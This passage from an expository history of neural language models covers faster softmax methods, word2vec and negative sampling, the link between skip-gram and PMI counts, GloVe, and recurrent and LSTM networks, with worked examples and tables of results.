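Morin and Bengio derived their tree from WordNet, a hand-made database that arranges words by meaning. Their model was more than 100 times faster than the original, but its predictions were considerably worse. Mnih and Hinton, in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, showed that much depends on the tree, and that a program can build a better one from text. Their network has no curved function in its hidden layer. It multiplies the vectors of the context words by weights for their positions and adds them up, which gives a predicted vector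 r for the next word. Every branching point has its own vector q and constant b, and

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r · q + b)))

They first trained this model on a random tree. For each word, they averaged the vectors r that the model had predicted wherever the word occurred. They split the words into two groups with similar averages, split each group again, and continued down to single words. This took a few minutes. A word that was hard to place could go into both groups and so appear at several leaves of the tree. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it.

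The table gives results on the Associated Press corpus.

| Model | Test perplexity | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 151.2 | 4 |
| Balanced tree built from vectors | 131.3 | 4 |
| Unbalanced tree built from vectors | 127.0 | 4 |
| Four trees joined, with repeated words | 112.1 | 32 |
| Same type of network with full softmax | 117.0 | 6,420 |
| Kneser-Ney, four words of context | 123.2 | |

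In a random tree, *Monday* and *Tuesday* may be on opposite sides of the root, and a single vector q has to separate two arbitrary halves of the vocabulary. That explains most of the gap between the first two rows. The joined trees beat the full softmax at 200 times its speed, but used about seven times as many output vectors. The full-softmax network also beat Kneser-Ney without help from a trigram model, which Bengio and colleagues had not shown on this corpus.

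A tree is fast only for computing the probability of a particular word. Computing the probabilities of all words still requires visiting all 17,963 branching points.

### Telling real words from noise

Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, kept the softmax model but trained it on an easier task. For each real next word, the program draws k noise words according to how common they are. The network then has to tell the real word from the noise. If the model gives a word the probability P(w | context) and its overall frequency is F(w), the probability that it is the real one is

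P(real | w) = P(w | context) / (P(w | context) + k F(w))

Suppose k = 25 and the model gives a probability of 0.02 to a word whose frequency is 0.001. The probability that the word is real rather than noise is then 0.02/(0.02 + 25 × 0.001) = 0.44. Training raises the word's score with a strength of 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 if it is real, and lowers it with a strength of 0.44 if it is noise. These strengths always lie between 0 and 1, whereas the weights in importance sampling can be arbitrarily large.

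This method, *noise-contrastive estimation*, avoids computing the softmax sum in P(w | context) during training. Mnih and Teh first let the model learn the sum for each context as an extra parameter. They then found that they could fix it at 1 and use e^score directly as the probability, with no loss in performance. Training pushes the actual sum towards 1 because the network does best at the task when e^score matches each word's true probability of following the context, and those probabilities add up to 1.

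On a corpus of 930,000 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, exact training took 21 hours and gave a test perplexity of 163.5. Noise-contrastive estimation took 1.5 hours and gave a perplexity of 163.1 with 25 noise words per real word, but 192.5 with only one. The measured speed-up was 14-fold, less than the 45-fold speed-up expected from operation counts, mainly because the network needed about twice as many passes through the text. Importance sampling failed in virtually every run, always because of enormous weights. Negative sampling, a simplified form of noise-contrastive estimation, later became a standard way to train word vectors without a full language model.

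### Fitting the vocabulary to graphics processors

By the mid-2010s, researchers trained most networks on graphics processors, which perform thousands of multiplications at once. On this hardware, fewer operations do not always mean less time. Grave, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs*, found that scoring 5 words took as long as scoring 50, which makes a chain of two-way decisions very inefficient. Their *adaptive softmax* uses a few large groups instead. The most frequent words form the *head*, which also contains one entry for each group of rarer words:

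P(w | context) = P_head(w | context) if w is in the head

P(w | context) = P_head(group of w | context) × P(w | group, context) if it is not

In the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, the most common 20% of the vocabulary covers 87% of the text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the head would contain the 2,000 most common words and one entry for the rest. The program would need to score the other 8,000 words only 13% of the time, so it would compute an average of 2,001 + 0.13 × 8,000 = 3,041 scores per training word. Grave and colleagues also gave rare words shorter output vectors, because a word that occurs only a few times provides too few examples to set many weights. They measured the processor's speed and used a program to choose the group sizes that minimise the total time.

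Brown and colleagues had already split the prediction into a group and a word within it in 1992, using word classes as the groups, and Goodman had proposed the same split in 2001 to save computation. In *Self-organized Hierarchical Softmax*, Shen, Pal and colleagues (2017) went back to groups of similar words and let the network form them. They started with about 210 random groups for a vocabulary of 44,000. After every 1,000 training steps, they moved words into the groups that the network had been predicting where those words occurred. One group ended up with *actor*, *author*, *singer* and *poet*, and another with *Iraq*, *Texas* and *Sweden*.

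Both teams trained the same type of network on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, but they used different computers and software. Each shortened time can therefore be compared only with the same team's time for the full softmax.

| Method | Perplexity | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax (Grave and colleagues) | 144 | 83 |
| Importance sampling | 166 | 41 |
| Groups by frequency, without a head | 166 | 34 |
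| Groups by similarity, without a head | 155 | 41 |
| Adaptive softmax | 147 | 30 |
| Full softmax (Shen and colleagues) | 144.2 | 77 |
| Groups learned during training | 144.8 | 20 |

The adaptive softmax's advantage grows with the vocabulary. For German, with 143,000 words, it reduced training time from 802 minutes to 110, and perplexity fell slightly, from 42 to 40. On the billion-word benchmark, which has a vocabulary of almost 800,000 words, a network with an adaptive softmax reached a perplexity of 43.9, compared with 67.6 for Kneser-Ney. Training took under three days on one graphics processor.

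### What the speed made possible

The French recogniser was an early practical success. An n-gram model first produced a graph of plausible transcriptions, and the network then rescored them. The program grouped requests for word probabilities that shared a context, so one pass through the network could handle each group. Rescoring took less than 5% of the length of the recording, which was fast enough for live use.

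Training was harder to speed up. One pass through the 508 million words of newspaper text would have taken more than 12 days, so Schwenk and Gauvain drew a new random portion of the text for each pass. Their n-gram model, trained on about 600 million words, had a perplexity of 70.2 and got 14.24% of words wrong. Mixing it with three networks lowered these figures to 65.9 and 13.61%. The drop in perplexity equals 0.09 bits per word, about the same as Bengio and colleagues had found on 14 million words of Associated Press news. So the networks still improved on counts with forty times as much text, though the languages and the networks differed.

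Mnih and Teh used their faster training method to train networks on 47 million words of old books, with a vocabulary of nearly 80,000 words. Each network took one or two days to train on a single processor core. They tested the networks on 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five grammatical candidates. The best n-gram model chose correctly 39% of the time and the best network 54.7%, while people can exceed 90%. One network with five words of context had a higher (worse) perplexity than the n-gram model with four, 129.8 against 121.5, but it answered 49.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the n-gram model. Perplexity averages over all words, many of which are easy to predict from the previous word or two, while this test depends on choosing the word that fits the meaning of the sentence.

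*Decoding with Large-Scale Neural Language Models Improves Translation* (Vaswani, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) combined the network of Bengio and colleagues with noise-contrastive estimation. A translation program compares a huge number of partial sentences, and computing a full softmax for each would be far too slow. If training has brought the softmax's sum close to 1, the program can use e^score as the probability of the one word it needs. Vaswani and colleagues used the network to rerank finished translations and also during the search for them. Across four language pairs, the network improved translations by up to 1.1 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with human translations.

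### Building words from pieces

All these methods keep a large vocabulary and reduce the computation needed to use it. Current models mostly use a smaller vocabulary made of pieces of words, or *subword tokens*. These are especially useful in languages such as Finnish that build long words from many parts, where most word forms in a corpus may occur only once.

A common way to choose the pieces is *byte-pair encoding*. It starts with single characters as tokens and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the corpus, adding each joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. Suppose a corpus contains *walk* 10 times, *walked* 6 times, *talk* 4 times and *talked* 5 times. The pairs *a l* and *l k* both occur 25 times. If the program joins *a l* first, it joins *al k* next, and the third merge produces *walk*, which occurs 16 times. The next two merges produce *ed* and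 *talk*.

Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. With these five merges, *balked* becomes *b*, *alk* and *ed*, so the model can predict it in three steps even though it is not in the corpus. The model can represent any word if the vocabulary includes every character, or every byte used to store characters.

A smaller vocabulary reduces the computation needed for each prediction, but it also splits a text into more tokens, so the model has to make more predictions and a context of fixed length covers less text. OLMo 2 1B has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, still more than five times as many entries to score as the Associated Press network had.

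### The output layer in current models

The output layer no longer accounts for most of the computation, because the rest of the network has grown much faster than the vocabulary. A model with 10 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a last hidden layer of 4,000 units has 400 million output weights, or 4% of the total. Computing the full softmax is therefore practical again.

Memory during training is a bigger problem. If one step covers 50,000 positions in the text and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the model produces 5 billion scores. At four bytes each they occupy 20 gigabytes, and the errors take up as much again. The hidden values from which the model computes the scores need only 0.8 gigabytes. The loss at each position depends on only two numbers, the score of the token that occurred and the logarithm of the sum of e^score over the vocabulary. A program can therefore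 score one block of tokens at a time, add each e^score to a running total and discard the scores, then compute them again when it needs them for the gradient. Wijmans and colleagues take this approach in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*. The processors in the 2003 cluster similarly exchanged only their partial sums.

The output layer also restricts which probabilities a model can express. For example, suppose a model has one hidden unit, no constants b, and output weights of −1 for *cold*, 0 for *warm* and 1 for *hot*. If the hidden value is a, the scores are −a, 0 and a. *Hot* is the most likely word when a is positive, and *cold* is when a is negative. The probability of *warm* can never exceed 1/3 in any context, however long the model is trained. The model also cannot give *cold* and *hot* a probability of 1/2 each, because they are equally likely only when a = 0,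 and then *warm* is as likely as they are.

The model's scores form a table with one row per context and one column per token. Each score is a sum of h products, each multiplying a hidden value by an output weight, so the whole table is a sum of h simple patterns and its *rank* is at most h. Adding the constants b raises the rank by at most one. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which raises it by at most one more. The table of log-probabilities therefore has a rank of at most h + 2. If the true table for a language has a higher rank, no amount of training text and no improvement to the earlier layers will let the model match it exactly. Yang and colleagues called this limit the *softmax bottleneck* in 2018.

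In the 2003 network, the direct connections raise the limit on rank because they let the scores depend on the 500 numbers in x as well as the 60 hidden values. For the Associated Press network, which has a vocabulary of 17,964, they raise the maximum rank from 62 to 562. But a model with a low rank can still come close to the right probabilities. On the Brown corpus, the network without direct connections had a slightly lower perplexity, so this limit was probably not the main constraint there.

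One remedy is to average the probabilities from several softmaxes, because the rank limit doesn't apply to the logarithm of an average. In the small example, averaging a softmax with a = 5 and one with a = −5 gives *cold* and *hot* just under 0.5 each and *warm* less than 0.01. The model must then score the whole vocabulary once for each softmax. Averaging also can't raise *warm* above 1/3, because no single softmax gives it more than that.

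## Word vectors trained on their own, and their link to counting

A network needs a softmax only if it has to produce probabilities. Researchers who wanted just the word vectors could choose a cheaper training task. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston separated the training of word vectors from the training of the systems that use them, according to *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). In a later version of their method, a network looked at 11 consecutive words and had to score the real middle word above a random replacement. Unlike a language model, it could use the words on both sides. Training these vectors on Wikipedia took two months, as Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) note in *Don't count, predict!*

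Joseph Turian and colleagues showed in 2010 that ready-made neural word vectors improve existing language software. Pennington and colleagues ran a similar test on a program that finds the names of people, places and organisations. To the 437,905 text features the program already used, they added a 50-number vector for each word in a five-word window. The program was scored out of 100, with both missed and wrongly reported names lowering the score. With Collobert and Weston's vectors, its score rose from 85.4 to 87.4 on news articles like those in its training set, and from 73.4 to 80.2 on a different collection. The gain was probably larger on the different collection because it contains more names that the labelled training set lacks, and the vectors, which are learned from far more text, can place those names near familiar ones.

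### Two tasks without a hidden layer

At Google, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, looked for the cheapest network that still gives good vectors. They released the resulting program as *word2vec*. Once a tree of yes-or-no decisions replaces the softmax, most of the remaining computation is in the hidden layer. With ten context words, 100 numbers per vector, 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million, the hidden layer needs 10 × 100 × 500 = 500,000 multiplications per prediction, and the tree only about 500 × 20 = 10,000. They therefore removed the hidden layer and trained the vectors on one of two tasks:

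- *Continuous bag of words* (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words, typically four on each side, and predicts the word in the middle.
- *Skip-gram* takes one word and predicts each of its neighbours separately. The program picks a random window size for each word, so it samples distant neighbours less often than close ones.

In *the dog barked loudly*, with one word of context on each side, CBOW predicts *dog* from the average of the vectors for *the* and *barked*. Skip-gram uses *dog* to predict *the* and *barked* separately. With the sizes above, CBOW needs about 3,000 operations per prediction instead of 511,000.

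Neither task uses word order within the window, so *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* give CBOW the same context for *bites*. Both tasks also use words that come after the target, so the models cannot assign a probability to a sentence by the chain rule and are not language models in the usual sense.

Mikolov and colleagues used the computation they saved to train on more text and learn longer vectors. A network of the type Bengio and colleagues designed took 14 days on about 180 processor cores to learn vectors of 100 numbers from six billion words of news. Skip-gram learned vectors of 1,000 numbers from the same text in an eighth of the processor time.

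### Negative sampling

In a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced *negative sampling* as an alternative to the tree. Like noise-contrastive estimation, it trains the model to tell real words from noise. Each word has two vectors, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour, or context. For every observed pair, the program draws k noise words and adjusts the vectors to increase

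log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · cₖ)

Here w is the vector of the central word, c is the context vector of its real neighbour, and c₁ to cₖ are the context vectors of the noise words. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the log-probability the model gives to the real pair being real. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), each of the other terms is the log-probability it gives to a noise pair being noise.

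At the start of training all the vectors are tiny, so every product is close to zero and every probability is close to 1/2. With k = 5 there are six terms of about −0.69 each, which add up to −4.16. The error on the real pair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the program adds 0.5 times the learning rate times c to w. It subtracts the same multiple of each noise vector from w, and corrects the context vectors in the same way. Each step therefore changes seven vectors, however large the vocabulary is. The corrections shrink as the model improves. When the product for a real pair reaches 3, its probability is 0.95 and the error is only 0.05.

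Two further choices mattered. The program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. It also discards many occurrences of frequent words before training, because *France* is informative next to *Paris* but not next to *the*. It keeps each occurrence of a word of frequency f with probability √(t/f), where t is typically 0.00001, so if a word makes up a thousandth of the text, about one occurrence in ten remains.

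With these methods, one pass through a billion words of news took 38 minutes, or 14 minutes when the program discarded frequent words. Bengio and colleagues had needed weeks to train on a far smaller corpus.

### The analogy test

Word vectors trained without a language model can't be scored by perplexity, so researchers needed another measure of quality. They had mostly judged vectors by reading lists of each word's nearest neighbours. Mikolov and colleagues built a test from questions such as "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?" The program computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector has the highest *cosine* with the result. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction.

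The test has 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals, currencies and family relations, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for vectors of 640 numbers, all trained on the same 320 million words.

| Source of the vectors | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (passes its hidden values on from word to word) | 9 | 36 |
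| Network of the type Bengio and colleagues designed | 23 | 53 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

The larger skip-gram vectors, trained on six billion words, scored 65.6% across all questions. Collobert and Weston's vectors scored 11.0% and Turian's about 2%, but these were trained on much smaller corpora, and most had far fewer dimensions.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rule that the program cannot answer with a word from the question. With this rule, the answer can be correct even when the arithmetic barely moves the vector. Suppose the vectors are (4, 1) for *king*, (4, −1) for *queen*, (−3, 1) for *man* and (−3, 0.5) for *woman*. Then king − man + woman is (4, 0.5), which is 0.5 away from *king* and 1.5 away from *queen*. *King* is closer, but it is excluded, so the answer is *queen*. A program that ignored *man* and *woman* and returned the nearest neighbour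 of *king* would also be marked correct.

The test is harder than it should be because it accepts only one word as correct and counts synonyms as errors. Baroni and colleagues point out that scores also depend on the number of candidate words, which ranged from 300,000 to a million across studies. The corpus matters too. Pennington and colleagues got better results on the meaning questions from 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia than from 4.3 billion words of news, probably because so many questions are about cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly.

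Some wrong answers are close to the right region of the space but don't fit the relation. Given *copper* and *Cu*, a skip-gram model completed *uranium* with *plutonium*, and given *big* and *bigger*, it completed *small* with *larger*. The same kind of subtraction can also reveal social biases that the vectors have absorbed from the corpus.

### What the products converge to

Training pushes skip-gram's vectors towards a table of counts, although skip-gram never builds one. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out which value of w · c is best for each word-context pair.

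Suppose a corpus yields one million word-context pairs. A certain word occurs in 1,000 of them, a certain context in 2,000, and the two occur together in 40. For each of the word's 1,000 pairs, the program draws five noise contexts, 5,000 in all. The context makes up 0.2% of the corpus, so about ten of these draws produce it. The pair therefore appears about 50 times in training, 40 times as a real pair and about ten as noise. The best probability the model can assign to the pair being real is 40/50 = 0.8. Since σ(x) = 0.8 when x = ln 4, the best value of the dot product of the two vectors is about 1.39.

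In general, if #(…) is the number of times something occurs among |D| pairs, the ratio of real to noise occurrences gives

w · c = log [#(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c))] − log k

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the word and the context, a measure that linguists had computed from counts since 1990. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If the words in the example were independent, they would occur together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. They actually occur together 20 times as often, so the PMI is ln 20 = 3.00, and subtracting ln 5 gives 1.39 again.

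PMI appears because negative sampling omits the frequency of the noise word from its formula, so the product of the vectors has to account for it. Noise-contrastive estimation includes that frequency, and its scores therefore approach the logarithm of an ordinary conditional probability.

The result assumes that training reaches the optimum and that noise words are drawn according to their plain frequencies. If those frequencies are raised to the power of 3/4, the same derivation holds as long as the context's frequency in the PMI is adjusted to match. Most importantly, the result assumes that the vectors are long enough for every product to take its own best value. In practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, and no set of 500-number vectors can match a full table of PMI values for all pairs of them.

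The table also contains targets that are impossible to reach, because two words that never occur together have a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity. Skip-gram handles these pairs well, since a dot product of −5 already gives a noise pair a 99.3% probability of being noise, and a lower product barely improves that probability. When the vectors cannot fit every pair, training favours the frequent ones because they supply the most training examples.

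Levy and Goldberg found that, with k = 5, skip-gram's objective was 39% off the optimum with 100 numbers per word, 36% with 500 and 7% with 1,000. They also used the counts directly, giving each word a row with one entry per context, equal to PMI − log k where that is positive and zero elsewhere. These rows came within 0.0001% of the optimum, but they got 47% right on a test of grammatical analogies, compared with 62% for skip-gram. A near-perfect fit to the objective therefore did not guarantee better vectors, and the errors that short vectors make in fitting the table may even help.

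### Fitting the counts directly

Pennington and colleagues started from the counts and designed a method, GloVe, to compress them. They motivate it with the words *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* is only 0.085 times as likely. *Water*, which is related to both, has a ratio of 1.36, and *fashion*, which is related to neither, has 0.96. The ratios pick out the difference between the two words better than the probabilities themselves. GloVe makes the difference between two word vectors, multiplied by a context vector, match the logarithm of this ratio:

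(ice − steam) · solid ≈ ln 8.9 = 2.19

(ice − steam) · fashion ≈ ln 0.96 = −0.04

This works if each product equals the logarithm of a count, apart from one constant per word and one per context. GloVe therefore minimises the sum, over all pairs that occur together, of

f(X) × (w · c + b_w + b_c − log X)²

where X is the number of joint occurrences and the two constants b are learned. (A pair that occurs d words apart adds only 1/d to the count.) The weight f(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 above that. A pair with a count of 40 has a weight of 0.50, and a pair with a count of one has 0.03, because a single occurrence may be chance. Pairs that never occur have no weight at all, which avoids the logarithm of zero and removes 75 to 95% of the table.

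If the two constants equaled log #(w) and log #(c), the product would be the PMI minus log |D|. GloVe and skip-gram thus fit almost the same table with different weights. GloVe answered 71.7% of the analogy questions correctly, skip-gram 69.1% and CBOW 65.7%, all trained on the same six billion words with vectors of 300 numbers. With 42 billion words, GloVe reached 75%. Pennington and colleagues concluded that counting and predicting are not dramatically different at a fundamental level, since both rely on the same statistics.

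### Prediction against counting

Baroni and colleagues had just reached a different verdict, calling their results a "thorough and resounding victory" for learned vectors over counts. They had long worked with count vectors and admitted that they had hoped to find the new methods overrated. From 2.8 billion words they built 36 sets of count vectors and 48 sets of CBOW vectors, and compared them on 14 measures. The best CBOW vectors equalled or beat the best count vectors on every measure. On 80 multiple-choice questions about synonyms, CBOW got 91% right and the count vectors 76%. On the analogy test, CBOW scored 68% and the count vectors 49%. For one set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for relatedness, the correlation with the ratings was 0.75 for CBOW and 0.62 for the count vectors. CBOW was also less sensitive to bad settings. On the same pairs, its worst version had a correlation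 of 0.60, compared with 0.16 for the worst count version.

One of their own results showed that word2vec's success depended on more than prediction, which should have raised doubts about the explanation. Collobert and Weston's vectors, which also came from a prediction task, did worse than the best count vectors on every measure and scored 11% on the analogy test.

In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan attributed much of word2vec's advantage over count vectors to its settings, most of which have an equivalent for counts. One of these is the power of 3/4 that word2vec applies to word counts when choosing noise words. It helps count vectors because PMI is known to be too high for rare contexts. In a corpus of a million pairs, if a context occurs once, next to a word with 1,000 occurrences, their PMI is ln 1,000 = 6.9, more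 than twice the value for the pair in the earlier example, which occurred together 40 times. Raising context counts to the power of 3/4 lowers these inflated values by treating rare contexts as more frequent than they are. On grammatical analogies, this change alone raised the best score for count vectors from 44% to 54%.

Baroni and colleagues had run word2vec with its recommended settings but had not applied equivalent settings to the count methods. They had also used the textbook form of singular value decomposition, which multiplies each pattern it finds by the pattern's strength. With windows of five words on each side, Levy and colleagues found that skipping this multiplication raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.53 to 0.62.

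Levy and colleagues trained 672 sets of vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, trying each method with all the settings that apply to it. They used one half of each test to choose the settings and the other half to score the vectors. The table gives results for windows of two words on each side. "PMI" is the uncompressed table of PMI values with negatives set to zero, and "compressed PMI" is the same table after singular value decomposition. The first four rows are correlations with human ratings, and the last two are shares of correct answers.

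| Test | PMI | Compressed PMI | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar words | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Related words | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Related words, larger set | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Rare words | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Analogies, meaning and grammar | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Analogies, grammar only | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

No method is best in every row, and most of the differences are small. In the last row, however, skip-gram scores 11 percentage points higher than the PMI table. Levy and colleagues suggest that grammar depends on contexts such as *the* and *had*, which skip-gram weights more heavily because they are frequent. The PMI table also discards negative values, so it loses useful information, such as the fact that verbs rarely follow *the*.

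The analogy rows use a different formula from the original test. Instead of adding and subtracting vectors, it chooses the word x that maximises

cos(x, king) × cos(x, woman) / cos(x, man)

With word2vec's special settings switched off, the PMI table scored 49% on the mixed analogies and skip-gram scored 53% using the original formula. With the new formula, the same vectors scored 65% and 55%. In this test, the choice of formula alone determined which method scored higher.

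The two comparisons of GloVe and skip-gram also gave different results. Pennington and colleagues represented each word in GloVe by the sum of its word vector and context vector, but did not do this for skip-gram. When Levy and colleagues allowed it for both, skip-gram did better than GloVe on every test, except that GloVe led by less than one point under the original analogy formula.

Levy and colleagues trained skip-gram on a corpus of 10.5 billion words in half a day, while the count tables took too much memory to handle efficiently. They recommend skip-gram as a reliable default for this reason and because it never did much worse than the best method.

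### Why analogies work and what is learned first

The link to PMI also helps to explain why analogies work at all. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assume that each attribute changes the word's neighbours independently. Suppose that *tiara* is ten times as common near royal words as near others, and three times as common near female words as near male ones. Relative to *man*, it then occurs 10 times as often near *king*, 3 times as often near *woman* and 30 times as often near *queen*. The plain ratios do not add up, because 10 − 1 + 3 is 12, not 30. Their logarithms do:

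ln 10 − ln 1 + ln 3 = ln 30

The same holds for every other context word. So if the products of the vectors match the PMI, king − man + woman and queen have the same product with every context vector. They must then be the same vector, provided that the context vectors point in enough different directions.

The logarithm also matters in experiments. When Pennington and colleagues compressed raw counts with singular value decomposition, the resulting vectors' accuracy on analogy questions was 7.3%. When they added one to each count and took the logarithm before compressing, accuracy was 60.1%.

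The attribute model also explains an odd earlier finding that analogies between male and female words persist even after all the direct pairs, such as *king* with *queen*, are removed from the data. They persist because the relation is spread over thousands of other contexts, such as *tiara*. Real attributes are not fully independent, but in simulations the analogies persisted despite moderate noise and the removal of 85% of the possible words. Researchers have since found similar straight-line structure inside large language models.

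Levy and Goldberg's result left open which approximation short vectors settle on. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of skip-gram. They replaced its loss with a simpler formula that is accurate while the products are small, and used one vector per word for both roles. If r is the number of times a pair occurs divided by the number expected by chance, the target for the product is no longer log r but

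(r − 1) / [(r + 1)/2]

For a weakly associated pair, with r = 1.5, the value is 0.40, close to the PMI of 0.41. For the pair with r = 20, it is 1.81 rather than the PMI of 3.00, and for a pair that never occurs, it is −2 rather than minus infinity. This avoids the extreme values that distort a direct compression of the PMI table.

With suitable weights on the word pairs, vectors of d numbers learn exactly the d strongest patterns in the table of these targets. If the vectors start out tiny, they learn the patterns one after another. A pattern of strength λ appears after a time of about

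(1/λ) × ln(λ/s)

where s is its small initial size. With s = 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 takes 0.92 units of time and a pattern of strength 5 takes 1.70. The loss falls in steps, one for each new pattern, until the vectors have no room for more. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics, and both the sequence of learning and the final vectors closely resembled those of word2vec. The exact solution does not cover every choice of weights, and for many choices nobody knows which approximation the vectors reach. *Context Staircase* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to the token embeddings of language models, again with small starting values, and relates their changing arrangement to a hierarchy of statistics computed from the training data.

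In Karkada and colleagues' solution, the final vectors depend only on how often words and pairs occur and on the training settings, so a program with a table of pair counts could compute them without reading a sentence. Skip-gram therefore uses only evidence that a counting program also has, and less than an n-gram model, which records the order of words. It differs from a table of counts by representing this information more compactly. A full table for the 189,533 words of the Wikipedia experiments has 36 billion cells, while two sets of 500-number vectors contain 190 million numbers. Each number has to help fit about 190 cells, so words with similar pair counts end up with similar vectors, and a pair that never occurred gets a value based on pairs that did.

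The equivalence does not extend to the full network of Bengio and colleagues, which did poorly with fixed vectors computed from counts. To predict the next word, a network must also learn how the vectors of several words combine in a particular order, and a table of unordered pairs does not record this.

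## From a fixed window of words to the transformer

Since 2003, researchers have changed how a network combines word vectors far more than they have changed the vectors themselves. The network of Bengio and colleagues joins the vectors of the last few words end to end and multiplies them by a table of weights. This design has three limits:

- The window is fixed. In *the keys that I left on the table are gone*, a network with five words of context has to predict *are* without *keys*.
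- Each position has its own weights, so what the network learns about the effect of *not* one word back does not apply to *not* two words back.
- Each word has one vector, whatever its sense.

Bengio and colleagues already suggested recurrent networks as a way to extend the context to a whole paragraph without adding many parameters.

### Carrying a state from word to word

A *recurrent* network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its *state*, which it updates after each word. Elman's network of 1990 was of this type. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, applied the same design to news text:

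s(t) = σ(A(w) + R s(t − 1))

P(next word) = softmax(V s(t))

Here s(t) is the state after word t, A(w) is the vector of that word, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The tables A, R and V are the same at every step, so the number of parameters does not depend on the length of the context, and there is no window size to choose.

Trained on 6.4 million words, a Kneser-Ney model had a perplexity of 221 and a single recurrent network had a perplexity of 171. Mixing three networks with the Kneser-Ney model lowered perplexity to 143. The advantage grew with the amount of training text. Adding one network to the Kneser-Ney model cut perplexity by 19% with 200,000 words, 22% with a million and 29% with 6.4 million, although the last network was also larger. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, had found a smaller advantage on their larger corpus. In a recogniser for recorded meetings,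 a network trained on 5.4 million words of similar speech got 24.2% of words wrong, compared with 24.5% for an n-gram model trained on more than 1.3 billion words from many sources.

The state can in principle carry information over any distance, but it is hard to train a network to do this. Mikolov and colleagues computed each correction from the current step alone, so no correction reached the earlier words directly. Passing corrections further back gives limited help, because they shrink or grow at each step. Take a network with one hidden unit and a recurrent weight of 2. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so each step multiplies the effect of an earlier word by at most 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Six steps after *keys*, at most 1/64 of its effect on the state remains, and after 20 steps at most about a millionth. With a weight of 8, the effect could double at every step, which makes training unstable.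 Mikolov and colleagues conceded that simple recurrent networks do not seem to capture truly long context, since a cache of recent words still improved their predictions.

### Longer memory and larger networks

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1997, the *long short-term memory* (LSTM). It gives each unit a memory cell, c, with the update

c(t) = f × c(t − 1) + i × g

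Here g is the new content, and the *gates*, f and i, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous state. If f stays at 0.99, the cell still holds 82% of its content after 20 words, while an f of 0 clears the cell immediately.

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained LSTMs on the billion-word benchmark. The table compares these LSTMs with earlier models.

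| Model | Test perplexity | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney, four words of context | 67.6 | 1.76 |
| Best earlier single model, a recurrent network with n-gram features | 51.3 | 20 |
| LSTM, 512 units | 54.1 | 0.82 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 43.7 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, two layers of 8,192 units | 30.6 | 1.8 |
| The same, with input vectors computed from spelling | 30.0 | 1.04 |

The best LSTM gained 1.17 bits per word over Kneser-Ney, and its advantage was largest on rare words. Much of the gain came from model size. A plain recurrent network was only about 5 points of perplexity worse than an LSTM of comparable size, while the largest LSTM was more than 23 points better than the smallest. Memory of earlier sentences cannot explain the gain, because the benchmark's sentences are shuffled.

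The model in the last row of the table replaces the embedding table with a small network that computes each word's vector from its letters. This reduces the input parameters from 820 million to 72 million and gives sensible vectors to words outside the vocabulary. For instance, the nearest neighbour of the misspelling *incerdible* is *incredible*.

### Translation and the origin of attention

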